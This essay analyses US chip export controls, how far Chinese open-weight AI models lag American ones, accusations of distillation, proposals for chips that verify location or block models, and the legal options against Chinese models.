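Huawei is China's main domestic source of AI chips. American officials estimated that it could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, although it planned to ship about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. By that ratio, Huawei's entire 2025 output would equal at most about 50,000 Nvidia chips, compared with ByteDance's reported 36,000 in Malaysia. This comparison is rough because it depends on which chips Liang meant. The House Select Committee on the CCP says experts generally consider Huawei's 910C comparable to Nvidia's older H100.

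Controls on chipmaking equipment have limited Huawei's output more clearly than controls on finished chips. Since 2019, the Netherlands has kept the most advanced lithography machines, which print the smallest features on a chip, out of China. The committee credits this policy with preventing China from making 5-nanometre chips at scale. China also makes almost no high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. But controls on less advanced machines were looser, and China spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment and services in 2024. Huawei also got round the controls by using foreign factories. Taiwan's TSMC made nearly three million chiplets (parts of a processor) for a Chinese design firm, Sophgo, which passed them on to Huawei.

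Money is another constraint. In 2025, America's four biggest technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI, while their Chinese rivals together invested less than $40 billion, according to figures that Cheung and Wang cite. The controls may explain part of this gap, because they limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. But the American companies also earn far more from cloud computing and advertising, so they would probably have spent more even without the controls.

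### How far behind Chinese models are

Testers often express the gap between Chinese and American models as a lag, the time between the first American model to reach a certain level and the Chinese model that matched it. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

| Chinese model | Test | Result |
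|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall ability | About 8 months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | About 6 months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, 70 short cyber tasks | About 4 months behind |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, attacks on simulated networks | About 7 months behind |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, attack on a simulated network | 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |
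| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis, overall ability | 46 points, against 58 for the leading American model |

The British institute's figures come from The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Open-weight models' lag in cyber abilities had narrowed from the six to ten months the institute estimated for most of 2025. The institute considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because the network tests cover fewer scenarios. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested up to April 2026.

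Other estimates cover a similar range. A Mozilla report puts the lag at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

Kimi K3 looked closer to the frontier on tests chosen by its developer, Moonshot. It generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Moonshot's results, according to Scientific American. But it scored 32.2% on a test of building exploits, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). UK AISI and CAISI found that it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models did so in about half of the 41 tasks. The exploit tests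 covered only cyber abilities, where Kimi may be weaker than in other areas.

The gap also tends to look larger when the tests are secret. On a public set of advanced high-school maths problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 78%. When the testing company Artificial Analysis made many of its tests secret in autumn 2026, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leading closed one rose from 3 points to 12, according to VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026). Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the ATOM Report, said the old ranking had overrated open-weight models.

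Developers may have trained their models on the public tests, or on very similar questions. Some public tests are also so easy that they don't separate the best models. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in other ways at the same time, so the nine extra points don't measure how much of the earlier performance came from such training.

### Why the lag may shrink while the gap stays the same

CAISI combines its tests into one scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. A difference of 400 points between models A and B means that A has ten times the odds of solving a task:

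$$\frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_B/(1-p_B)}=10^{(S_A-S_B)/400}$$

Here p is a model's chance of solving the task and S is its score. If B solves half of a set of equally difficult tasks, A's odds of solving each one are ten to one, so A solves about 91% of them.

To turn a gap in scores into a lag in months, one also has to know how fast American models have been improving. If their progress is roughly steady:

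$$\text{lag in months}\approx\frac{\text{gap in points}}{\text{American gain per month}}$$

A Chinese model that is 200 points behind lags by eight months if American models gain 25 points a month, but by only four months if they gain 50. The lag can therefore halve without the Chinese model getting any closer in ability. Faster American progress could explain some of the narrowing that the British institute found. The institute said that two closed models in April 2026 had made some of the largest gains in cyber abilities since it began testing.

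### How much of the lag comes from the controls

Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have achieved without chip controls, so their lag behind the frontier doesn't by itself show how much the controls delayed them. A lag of seven months would mean a delay of five months if their best models would otherwise have been two months behind, but no delay if they would have been seven months behind anyway.

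Mistral in France and the American makers of open-weight models don't face the chip export controls that Chinese developers do, but their best models trail the best Chinese ones. Access to chips is therefore not enough to build a leading open model. Frontier companies also have more money than Mistral, and they keep their best models closed.

Computing power still matters, which is why American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Liang told investors that China has only 5% of America's computing power and is two years behind as a result. Measured lags are only four to nine months, so Chinese developers seem to be making up for much of the shortage through efficient training, rented chips and distillation. Liang also had reason to emphasise the shortage, since the investors might give DeepSeek money for chips.

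The cyber lag might have narrowed faster without the controls, so its narrowing doesn't show that they failed. The controls could also take years to have their full effect. Chips that Chinese companies bought before a rule changed keep working, and until November 2026 those companies could rent substitutes for many of the chips they couldn't buy.

The February 2027 deadline may provide a better test. It should hurt companies that train on rented chips abroad, as ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly do, more than companies that already train in China. If the first group's models fell further behind over the following year while the second group's kept pace, that would be good evidence that the rule had worked. The comparison would be less clear if, in the same year, Beijing released the H200s from Hong Kong or American companies got better at preventing distillation.

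The lag also affects how much users would lose if Beijing stopped Chinese developers from releasing new open models. Suppose the best open model from another country is 12 months behind the frontier. A halt would eventually set users back eight months if the best Chinese model is four months behind, but only three months if it is nine months behind. By slowing Chinese developers, chip controls could therefore reduce Beijing's leverage over users of open models.

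This works only if the other developers don't slow down too, and some of them build on Chinese models. In the meantime, users would have a worse free model than they otherwise would.

### Distillation as a substitute for chips

Distillation lets a developer benefit from computing that another company has already done. An American company might spend months training a model to solve hard programming problems. A Chinese developer can then train its own model on the American model's solutions, which takes far less computing than discovering them by trial and error.

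In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens from these models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also describe distillation as the core of the companies' development work and say it makes developing a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper.

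Developers could save a lot of money by training on an American model's answers, but they still need a great many chips to build a model capable of learning from them. At Fable 5's list price of $50 per million output tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $500,000, while ByteDance's project in Malaysia was worth more than $2.5 billion. But ten billion tokens is less than 0.1% of the roughly 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train the original V3.

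That makes it doubtful that distillation is the "core" of the work, at least in terms of computing. It could still account for much of a model's skill at reasoning or programming, because developers often teach these skills in a later stage of training that uses less data. The advisory's summary doesn't estimate how many months or chips distillation saved.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. Neither could have helped with the original R1, which came out in January 2025. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions of V3, but only after the period the agencies give. These inconsistencies make the lists of models less reliable as evidence about any particular release,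 though they don't undermine the whole accusation.

Chip controls can't prevent distillation, because the American company's chips produce the answers. Preventing it is mainly up to the companies that run the models. The agencies advise them to watch for suspicious use, share information and subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers to make the data less useful.

If these defences work, Chinese developers will have to do more of the training themselves, and the chip shortage will hurt them more. A developer that relies on distillation also has to wait for an American model to learn from, which makes it easier to follow closely than to take the lead.

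### Did the shortage of chips encourage open release?

A company that serves a model itself needs more chips as it gains customers. If it publishes the weights, hosting companies and users can supply the chips instead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built. Chan thinks limited computing power makes open release more attractive but doesn't fully explain it. If he is right, American chip controls have helped Chinese open models spread.

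Moonshot had already planned to publish Kimi K3's weights when demand exceeded its computing capacity and forced it to stop taking new subscribers. It published them a week later. That shortage can't have caused the decision, but Moonshot may have expected a shortage, which would fit this explanation.

Differences between companies offer some support for the idea that chip shortages encourage open releases. ByteDance, which rents large clusters, keeps its main models closed, as Alibaba, which has its own cloud business, has done with some of its best. Start-ups with fewer chips, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish their strongest models. But ByteDance and Alibaba already have hundreds of millions of customers, while start-ups need publicity, so the same pattern could have appeared even if every company had plenty of chips.

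Z.ai's history is harder to reconcile with the idea that chip scarcity was the main reason Chinese labs opened their models. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed two years after the chip controls began, and it later opened its models to gain publicity and win American customers' trust. Meta had no trouble buying chips, yet it published Llama's weights in 2023.

Jin and colleagues provide the closest thing to a statistical test. They looked at repositories (online project folders) for language-model software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted forks, which are copies that other developers make in order to work on a project themselves, around major American policy announcements. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per repository for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for projects associated with the United States:

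$$0.143-0.012=0.131$$

That is about one extra fork per Chinese project every eight weeks. The difference was largest around export controls on chips.

The timing is suggestive, but ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 controls and drew programmers everywhere to language models. If Chinese programmers responded more strongly to ChatGPT because more of them were new to the field, the numbers would look much the same. Forks also measure developers' interest in open software, while the claim about scarcity concerns companies' decisions to publish weights. China's government had been promoting open-source software since well before 2022.

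The chip shortage has probably given Chinese developers more reason to release open weights, which was already an attractive strategy. It has also changed where foreigners use Chinese models. Customers Moonshot can't serve have to use another host or run their own copy, and Moonshot can't cut them off from either. The shortage therefore tends to make foreign users less dependent on Chinese developers for access, but no less dependent on them for the next release.

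Serving a popular model may take surprisingly few chips. Dax Raad, a co-founder of the software company OpenCode, estimated that one high-end Nvidia rack costing $6 million to $7 million could have handled nearly all of DeepSeek's OpenRouter traffic on October 27, 2026, VnExpress reports. OpenRouter accounts for only part of DeepSeek's use, so the company needs far more than one rack. But a Chinese company could rent a rack of 72 B200s abroad and use less than a quarter of the November rule's allowance.

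### The chips needed to run a copy

Someone who runs a downloaded model needs enough memory to hold its weights. The number of chips is:

$$n=\left\lceil\frac{N\times b/8}{M}\right\rceil$$

N is the number of weights, b the number of bits in each, and M the memory of one chip in bytes. Dividing by eight turns bits into bytes, and the brackets mean rounding up. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights takes at least ten H200s.

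| Bits per weight | Memory for Kimi K3's weights | H200 chips, for the weights alone | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 10 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 20 | 3 |
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 40 | 5 |

Ten chips would leave only 10 gigabytes for everything else, including the memory the model needs to keep track of each conversation. The published files are also slightly larger than the calculation suggests, at 1.56 terabytes. Companies usually buy these chips in servers of eight. Two such servers have almost 2.3 terabytes of memory, which leaves about 700 gigabytes for users' conversations.

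A busy service would need more servers to answer all its users quickly, but two are enough to run a private copy. Most downloaded models are far smaller. A Qwen model with four billion weights needs only 2 gigabytes of memory at four bits per weight, so it can run on an ordinary laptop.

Most adopters can easily obtain these chips lawfully. A German company can buy the servers or rent them from an American cloud company. CAISI ran its copy of GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with Nvidia chips. The November rule on remote access restricts computing for companies based in China and other embargoed countries, so it doesn't apply to the German company. Even a Chinese-owned company renting 16 H200s in Frankfurt would use only about 2% of the threshold.

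The same rule affects some foreign adopters in another way. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government fears that buyers will pass them on to China. A ministry in Jakarta that wants two servers of its own may have to wait while the exporter applies. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, so the ministry might find it easier to rent from an American company's local data centre.

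Neither arrangement would keep the ministry from using Kimi K3. Washington could refuse the licence for the servers, but the ministry could not then run a large American open-weight model either. The ministry might also turn to Huawei, and then depend on China for its chips as well as its model.

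## Whether chips could be made to control which models run

Export controls limit who can get a chip, but not what its owner runs on it. Engineers could in principle build chips that check each model before running it and block some of them. Congress is close to passing a law based on the much simpler idea of checking where a chip is. A chip that could distinguish Kimi K3 from Llama would be far harder to build. For most users of Chinese models, it would also achieve little that an ordinary law couldn't.

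### How the mechanisms work

Much of the current discussion goes back to two 2024 studies, by Aarne, Fist and Withers for CNAS and by Kulp and colleagues for RAND. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) draws on both and surveys the mechanisms engineers have designed since. Most of these mechanisms start with a secret key stored inside the chip. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a message came from that chip.

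Location verification uses the key to estimate how far away a chip is:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

$$d\le\frac{v\,t}{2}$$

Here t is the round-trip time and v is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a busy network also causes delays.

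Remote attestation gives a distant party, the verifier, evidence of what software a machine is running. As the machine starts, a security processor hashes each piece of software that loads. It signs the hashes together with a random number from the verifier, which shows that the record is new. The verifier then compares the hashes with those of software it trusts. If the trusted software also hashes the model's weights before loading them, the record can identify the exact model file.

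Trusted execution keeps a program in an isolated, encrypted part of the machine, where even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. Most of these protected areas are in ordinary processors rather than AI chips. Gomes cites tests in which DeepSeek models ran, on average, about 12 times faster on AI chips than on ordinary processors. Nvidia has begun to extend the protection to its chips.

A usage licence is a signed permit for a particular chip, with an expiry date. The chip's security module can check it without an internet connection. When the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops until the operator gets a new one. The issuer could also limit how much computing the licence allows, and a meter in the chip would count the amount used.

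A 2025 proposal called FlexHEG combines several of these functions in a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could show, for example, that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the model.

| Mechanism | Where the chip is | Who operates it | How much computing it does | Which model it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
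| Location verification | Yes, roughly | No | No | No |
| Remote attestation | No | No | If trusted software keeps count | If trusted software hashes the weights |
| Usage licence | No | The registered licence holder, who may have other customers | If the chip has a meter | No |
| Trusted execution | No | No | No | Only with attestation |

Only the last column matters for foreign weights. Even a perfect meter couldn't distinguish a Chinese model from an American one of the same size and design, because both require about the same amount of arithmetic per token.

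### The Chip Security Act

In 2025, Democratic congressman Bill Foster told Reuters about plans for a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and preventing chips from starting up without a proper licence. The Chip Security Act, which Republican Bill Huizenga introduced that May with Foster as a cosponsor, is milder. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that an early draft excluded consumer hardware and avoided mandatory kill switches. The draft left the options of slowing chips down or collecting data on their use to a later study.

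The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate might add it to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures in December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The defence bill published on December 8 includes language from the Act (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on the bill within days.

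The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must help show whether someone has diverted the chip illegally, but it doesn't have to be inside the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could choose periodic audits of the buyer's site instead of location checks. Rehman, who admits to having no legal background, also objects that the text doesn't require surprise inspections, so a buyer might have time to prepare.

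The Act's supporters have a good answer to doubts about whether location checks are possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately said they could track chips, though they never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, says that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100. Sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* say that Alphabet already tracks the location of its own AI chips.

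So location checks are probably practical, and they could make smuggling harder. But the B200s that ByteDance was reportedly deploying in Malaysia would pass the check, because they would be where the exporter said they were. Chips that a German company used to run Qwen in Frankfurt would pass too. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027, which would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. That would give the government more control over who uses a chip, but not over which model it runs.

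### A chip that refuses unapproved models

If Congress went much further and required American chips to block certain Chinese models, trusted software would have to identify those models as it loaded their weights. This is because an AI chip receives blocks of numbers and instructions for multiplying them, and nothing in that arithmetic identifies the developer.

The simplest method would be to check each model file's hash against a list of banned hashes. This would catch an exact copy of Kimi K3, but fine-tuning or compression changes the hash. The list would need a new entry for each of the roughly 200 Qwen derivatives uploaded every day, and it would still omit models that companies had fine-tuned privately.

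A more tolerant method would measure how similar two sets of weights are. One common measure treats each set as a long list of numbers, w and w′, and calculates:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{w\cdot w'}{\|w\|\,\|w'\|}$$

The top multiplies matching weights and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for their overall size. Identical lists score 1, while unrelated ones would usually score near 0. A toy model with only three weights shows how this works:

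| Version | Weights | Same hash as the original? | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50, −0.30, 0.80 | Yes | 1 |
| After light fine-tuning | 0.51, −0.29, 0.80 | No | 0.9999 |
| Rounded to the nearest quarter | 0.50, −0.25, 0.75 | No | 0.999 |

Light fine-tuning and compression therefore don't rule out the idea, but heavier changes are more of a problem. With a strict threshold, the chip will miss heavily retrained models, and with a loose one, it may block models unrelated to China. Gomes's survey describes no chip that recognises a model after fine-tuning, and lists model fingerprinting only among software measures.

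Wrongly blocking a model could be expensive. An auditor who gets a false match from a test like that of Nikolić and colleagues can investigate further. But if chips relied on an equally accurate test, 5 to 10 of every 100 refusals, and perhaps more, would stop an innocent company's product.

Congress would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, but Anysphere did most of its training. Inkling was trained partly on Kimi's output, and a model trained that way may have weights nothing like Kimi's. A test that compares weights can't settle whether the law should ban either model.

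An approval list would avoid the problem of recognition, because the chip would run only files that an authority had signed. But Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, and every new version of each would need a signature, as would a hospital's privately fine-tuned Llama. Developers constantly change and test a model's weights during training, so they would need an exemption, and a broad one would make the rule largely ineffective. People also use the same chips for work that involves no listed model, such as weather simulation.

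### Old chips, Chinese chips and laptops

Chips already sold would not have the feature. Their makers might be able to add some functions through software, as the H100 prototypes suggest, but Gomes accepts that older chips would run for years with few or no guarantees. Gomes argues that controls on new chips are enough because old chips will make up a shrinking share of computing power. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the feature, today's chips would provide an eighth of the total after three years.

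That argument works better for training than for running a published model. A frontier developer needs huge numbers of the newest chips, while a ministry needs only two servers to run a copy of Kimi K3, and those servers will run it just as well in three years. The roughly 600,000 H200s sitting in Hong Kong in autumn 2026 would be enough to run about 37,500 copies.

Huawei would have no reason to build an American list into its chips. It could advertise Ascend as hardware that runs any model, and the rule would give customers who wanted to keep using Qwen, a free Chinese model, a new reason to buy Chinese hardware as well.

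Small models would also mostly escape chip-based controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others. The smallest run on a laptop, and small models account for most downloads. A rule limited to data-centre chips would miss models run on laptops, and extending it to laptops would require the government to approve software on privately owned computers.

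Gomes replies to such objections that door locks don't prevent every burglary but are still worth having. This is a fair defence of location checks, since smugglers already break the law and a check makes smuggling harder. But most adopters of Chinese models aren't trying to evade anything. If Washington banned Qwen, Airbnb would presumably stop using it even if its chips could still run it. Chips that blocked Qwen would strengthen the ban only against people willing to ignore it, who would also be the most likely to look for chips without the feature.

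### Using the hardware to support open models

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants to use hardware protections for nearly the opposite purpose. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so published weights are often their best chance of having one under their own control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that governments should let the weights circulate and verify how people run them, because restrictions would push people towards unmonitored tools and foreign cloud services.

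The evidence that restrictions drive people to covert use is thin. Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that staff used prohibited public AI tools. Employees who use a banned chatbot at work are in a very different position from a country that has lost access to a model. Even if this prediction is wrong, the proposal could still solve a practical problem for adopters.

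Suppose a health ministry rents servers to run GLM-5.2. An independent laboratory tests the model and publishes a hash of the model file. The host loads the file into a protected area, and the hardware signs a record of the hash and the surrounding software. The ministry can then check that the host is running the version the laboratory tested, and the host can't read the patients' data. Laminator, a research system that Gomes describes, also lets a developer prove that a particular model achieved a particular test score.

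The signed record, like a matching hash, wouldn't rule out a backdoor, and a certified test score would help only if the test could detect one.

For chips with these features, Gomes suggests three starting rules:

- Developers would keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- Each copy of the most capable models would be tied to a verified machine, to prevent unauthorised copying.
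- Chips would report regularly that they were following the rules, and would lose some of their abilities if they missed a report.

The rule on copying would restrict how people deploy models, though Gomes says the rules wouldn't. Anyone may copy GLM-5.2 under its MIT licence. To tie each copy to a verified machine, Z.ai would have to stop publishing usable weights and instead release weights that only approved hardware could unlock. Users would then lose much of what makes an open-weight model valuable to them.

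The technology is also far from handling large models. Keyfort, one of the systems Gomes relies on, can move a protected program between machines with a 0.7-second interruption, but the researchers measured this with at most 16 kilobytes of stored data. Kimi K3's files are nearly 100 million times as large.

### Cloud companies as a checkpoint

Few users own enough hardware for the largest models, so cloud companies could check what their customers run. This approach is appealing because the industry is concentrated. Gomes cites figures showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and that only 30 countries have public cloud regions offering AI chips.

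Whether a cloud company knows which models run on its servers depends on the service it sells. If customers choose Kimi K3 from a menu of hosted models, the company knows. The government could order it to remove Kimi, or make it liable for hosting the model, without changing any chips. If customers rent a bare server and upload their own files, the company knows who is paying and for how many hours, but not necessarily which model they are running.

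To find out which model a customer is running, an American cloud company would have to inspect the customer's files or demand a signed record of the weights. Many businesses would object to that inspection, since a bank's fine-tuned model, for example, may contain traces of its customers' data. Trusted execution exists partly to prevent the cloud company from seeing such files. The customer could send a hash of the weights without revealing them, but private fine-tuning changes the hash, so it would not match any list of known models.

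The defence bill would have the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. This would regulate who may rent the chips, which is easier to check than which models run on them. The November rule on data centres already does this for Chinese companies.

Gomes also cites a 2024 warning by the researcher Lennart Heim that a remote off-switch could deter even friendly countries from using American chips. Foreign customers have a recent reason to take that seriously, because they lost Fable 5 in a single evening. Gomes proposes requiring several governments to approve any shutdown, keeping public logs, and having the rules expire unless renewed. These safeguards might reassure buyers, but Washington would have to give up sole control over American-designed chips.

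The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location verification would increase chip exports. If officials could confirm where chips were, they could safely approve more sales, and fewer countries would turn to Chinese alternatives. It adds that the checks protect privacy. Both claims are plausible for a system that reports only which country a chip is in, but they don't apply to a check on which models it runs. A buyer in Jakarta would have to let the US government choose its software and would get no extra chips in return.

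Customers could also rent elsewhere, including from Tencent or Huawei. A German company that left an American cloud to keep using a Chinese model might end up on a Chinese cloud, where Beijing could order the provider to cut it off.

### Effects on access, trust and future releases

A chip that refuses to run unapproved models would make users' access to models less secure. If the chip needed a regularly renewed licence or an updated list of approved models, whoever issued these, most likely the US government, could remotely stop a model that the user had already downloaded. Users would then depend on Washington for access to models that Beijing can't easily cut off.

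Attestation would slightly reduce the need for trust by protecting users from a host that substituted another model or a criminal who altered the file. A chip could protect users from sabotage by the original developer only by blocking the model altogether, and they would then have to trust the replacement's developer.

Location verification might slightly reduce dependence on future releases by making it harder for Chinese developers to train on smuggled chips and keep their lead over other open developers. Requiring chips to block Chinese models would end that dependence, but only by forcing users to switch at once. A company whose chips blocked Qwen would have to do the same engineering work as one that Beijing had cut off from new versions, and it couldn't keep running its old copy while it looked for a replacement.

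## Laws, purchasing rules and domestic alternatives

American law can control what American companies buy, whom they pay and which models they host, but it can't delete Kimi K3 from a server in Nairobi. By December 2026 the US government had used few of these powers against Chinese open models. Most of them would do little for users in other countries, and some would leave those users worse off. A good open model from outside China would help them more, provided someone keeps funding new versions.

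### Why export law leaves published weights alone

American export rules cover what leaves the United States and what foreigners in the country can obtain. A company in Ohio that downloads Qwen is importing it, so the rules don't apply to the download.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended export law to model weights, creating a new category for models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. But it exempted every model whose developer had published the weights. Gomes points out that this exemption automatically covered Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. Export law has long exempted freely available information, because a licence requirement achieves little when a foreign buyer can get the same file from a public website.

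The threshold alone would have let DeepSeek's models through. A common rule of thumb for the computing that goes into training is:

$$C\approx 6ND$$

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. On a Lawfare podcast about the rule, Lennart Heim said that no public model had reached the threshold.

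The Trump administration never enforced these controls on weights, the export-control specialist Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk. It instead used a private letter for its June order to Anthropic. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog gives reasons to doubt that customers' access to a hosted model counts as an export. Under the regulations, "theoretical or potential access" to technology isn't a release of it. The government could answer that access is enough to copy a model by distillation. Either way, this power applies to American closed models, and using it makes downloaded Chinese weights more attractive.

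If export controls are to work at chokepoints, as Khawam proposes, the chokepoints for open models must come before publication. Besides chips, the candidates include training data and access to American models. The House committees' November report cites a Forbes estimate that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year from Chinese labs, according to Bot Mutiny, and the chairmen want more scrutiny of those sales. On access, *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese labs had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

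Stricter account checks could slow the next Chinese model without new chip rules. A bill before the House, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would punish foreign companies that copy American models through large-scale fraud, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. Neither measure would affect a model that someone had already downloaded.

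### What officials proposed after Kimi K3

A week before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, CNBC reported that the administration wanted American companies to use fewer Chinese models, according to *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026). On July 20, Axios reported that officials were considering purchasing restrictions, regulatory pressure and cybersecurity warnings, which might discourage companies from using the models without an outright ban. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays the Axios story and adds that the Commerce Department had looked into putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List the year before.

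Two days later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. He also said Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations could be "on the table".

Stout objects that both accusations concern what Moonshot did before it published the weights, not the publication itself. If they are true, Moonshot could have used the same fake accounts and the same servers to build a closed model. Penalties might still deter other developers from similar conduct.

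Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, predicted that the administration would create diffuse "regulatory risk" around Chinese models rather than ban them. That could be quite effective, because a company choosing a model for the next five years has to consider whether the model will stay legal. A warning also gives opponents less to challenge in court than a ban does.

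### The Entity List, sanctions and hosting bans

ChinaTechNews writes that putting a lab on the Entity List would effectively block Americans from its technology unless they had a licence. According to Stout, however, a listing restricts exports to the company and doesn't stop an American from downloading a model it has published.

Z.ai's experience supports Stout's argument. Although Z.ai is on the list, CAISI, which is part of the department that keeps the list, downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and tested it. A listing makes it harder for the developer to buy American technology, so it affects users in much the same way as chip controls do.

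Financial sanctions go further, because they can forbid Americans to deal with a company at all. Their effect would depend on the model's licence, and would be greatest for models whose developers have begun to charge for them. If sanctions prevented a large American host from signing the agreement that Moonshot requires for Kimi K3, the host could no longer lawfully sell the model, and its customers would have to go elsewhere. The MIT licence on GLM-5.2 involves no contract or payment, so there would be much less to forbid.

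Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which exempts informational materials such as books and films. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the government's 2020 restrictions on TikTok, and Stout expects the same problem if officials try to ban a free model file. A file of 2.8 trillion numbers may not be information in the way a film is, but the government would have to convince a court of that.

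The Commerce Department can also prohibit transactions in communications technology from countries it considers adversaries. In 2024 it used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States. People who already had the software could legally keep it, but antivirus software loses most of its value without updates. A similar order could stop Alibaba from selling Qwen through its cloud to American customers. It would have much less effect on a company running its own copy, which receives no updates from Alibaba. The power rests on the same emergency law, so the exemption could come up again. Stout thinks restrictions on services and transactions have the best chance in court.

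In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University argues that a ban on open weights could be enforced through the companies that host them, although many people think it could not be. Most users get the models from Hugging Face or run them on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all four companies are subject to American law. The ban MacCarthy has in mind would cover models that fail a safety assessment, whatever their country of origin. MacCarthy accepts that some people would still find copies, as some still find illegal guns.

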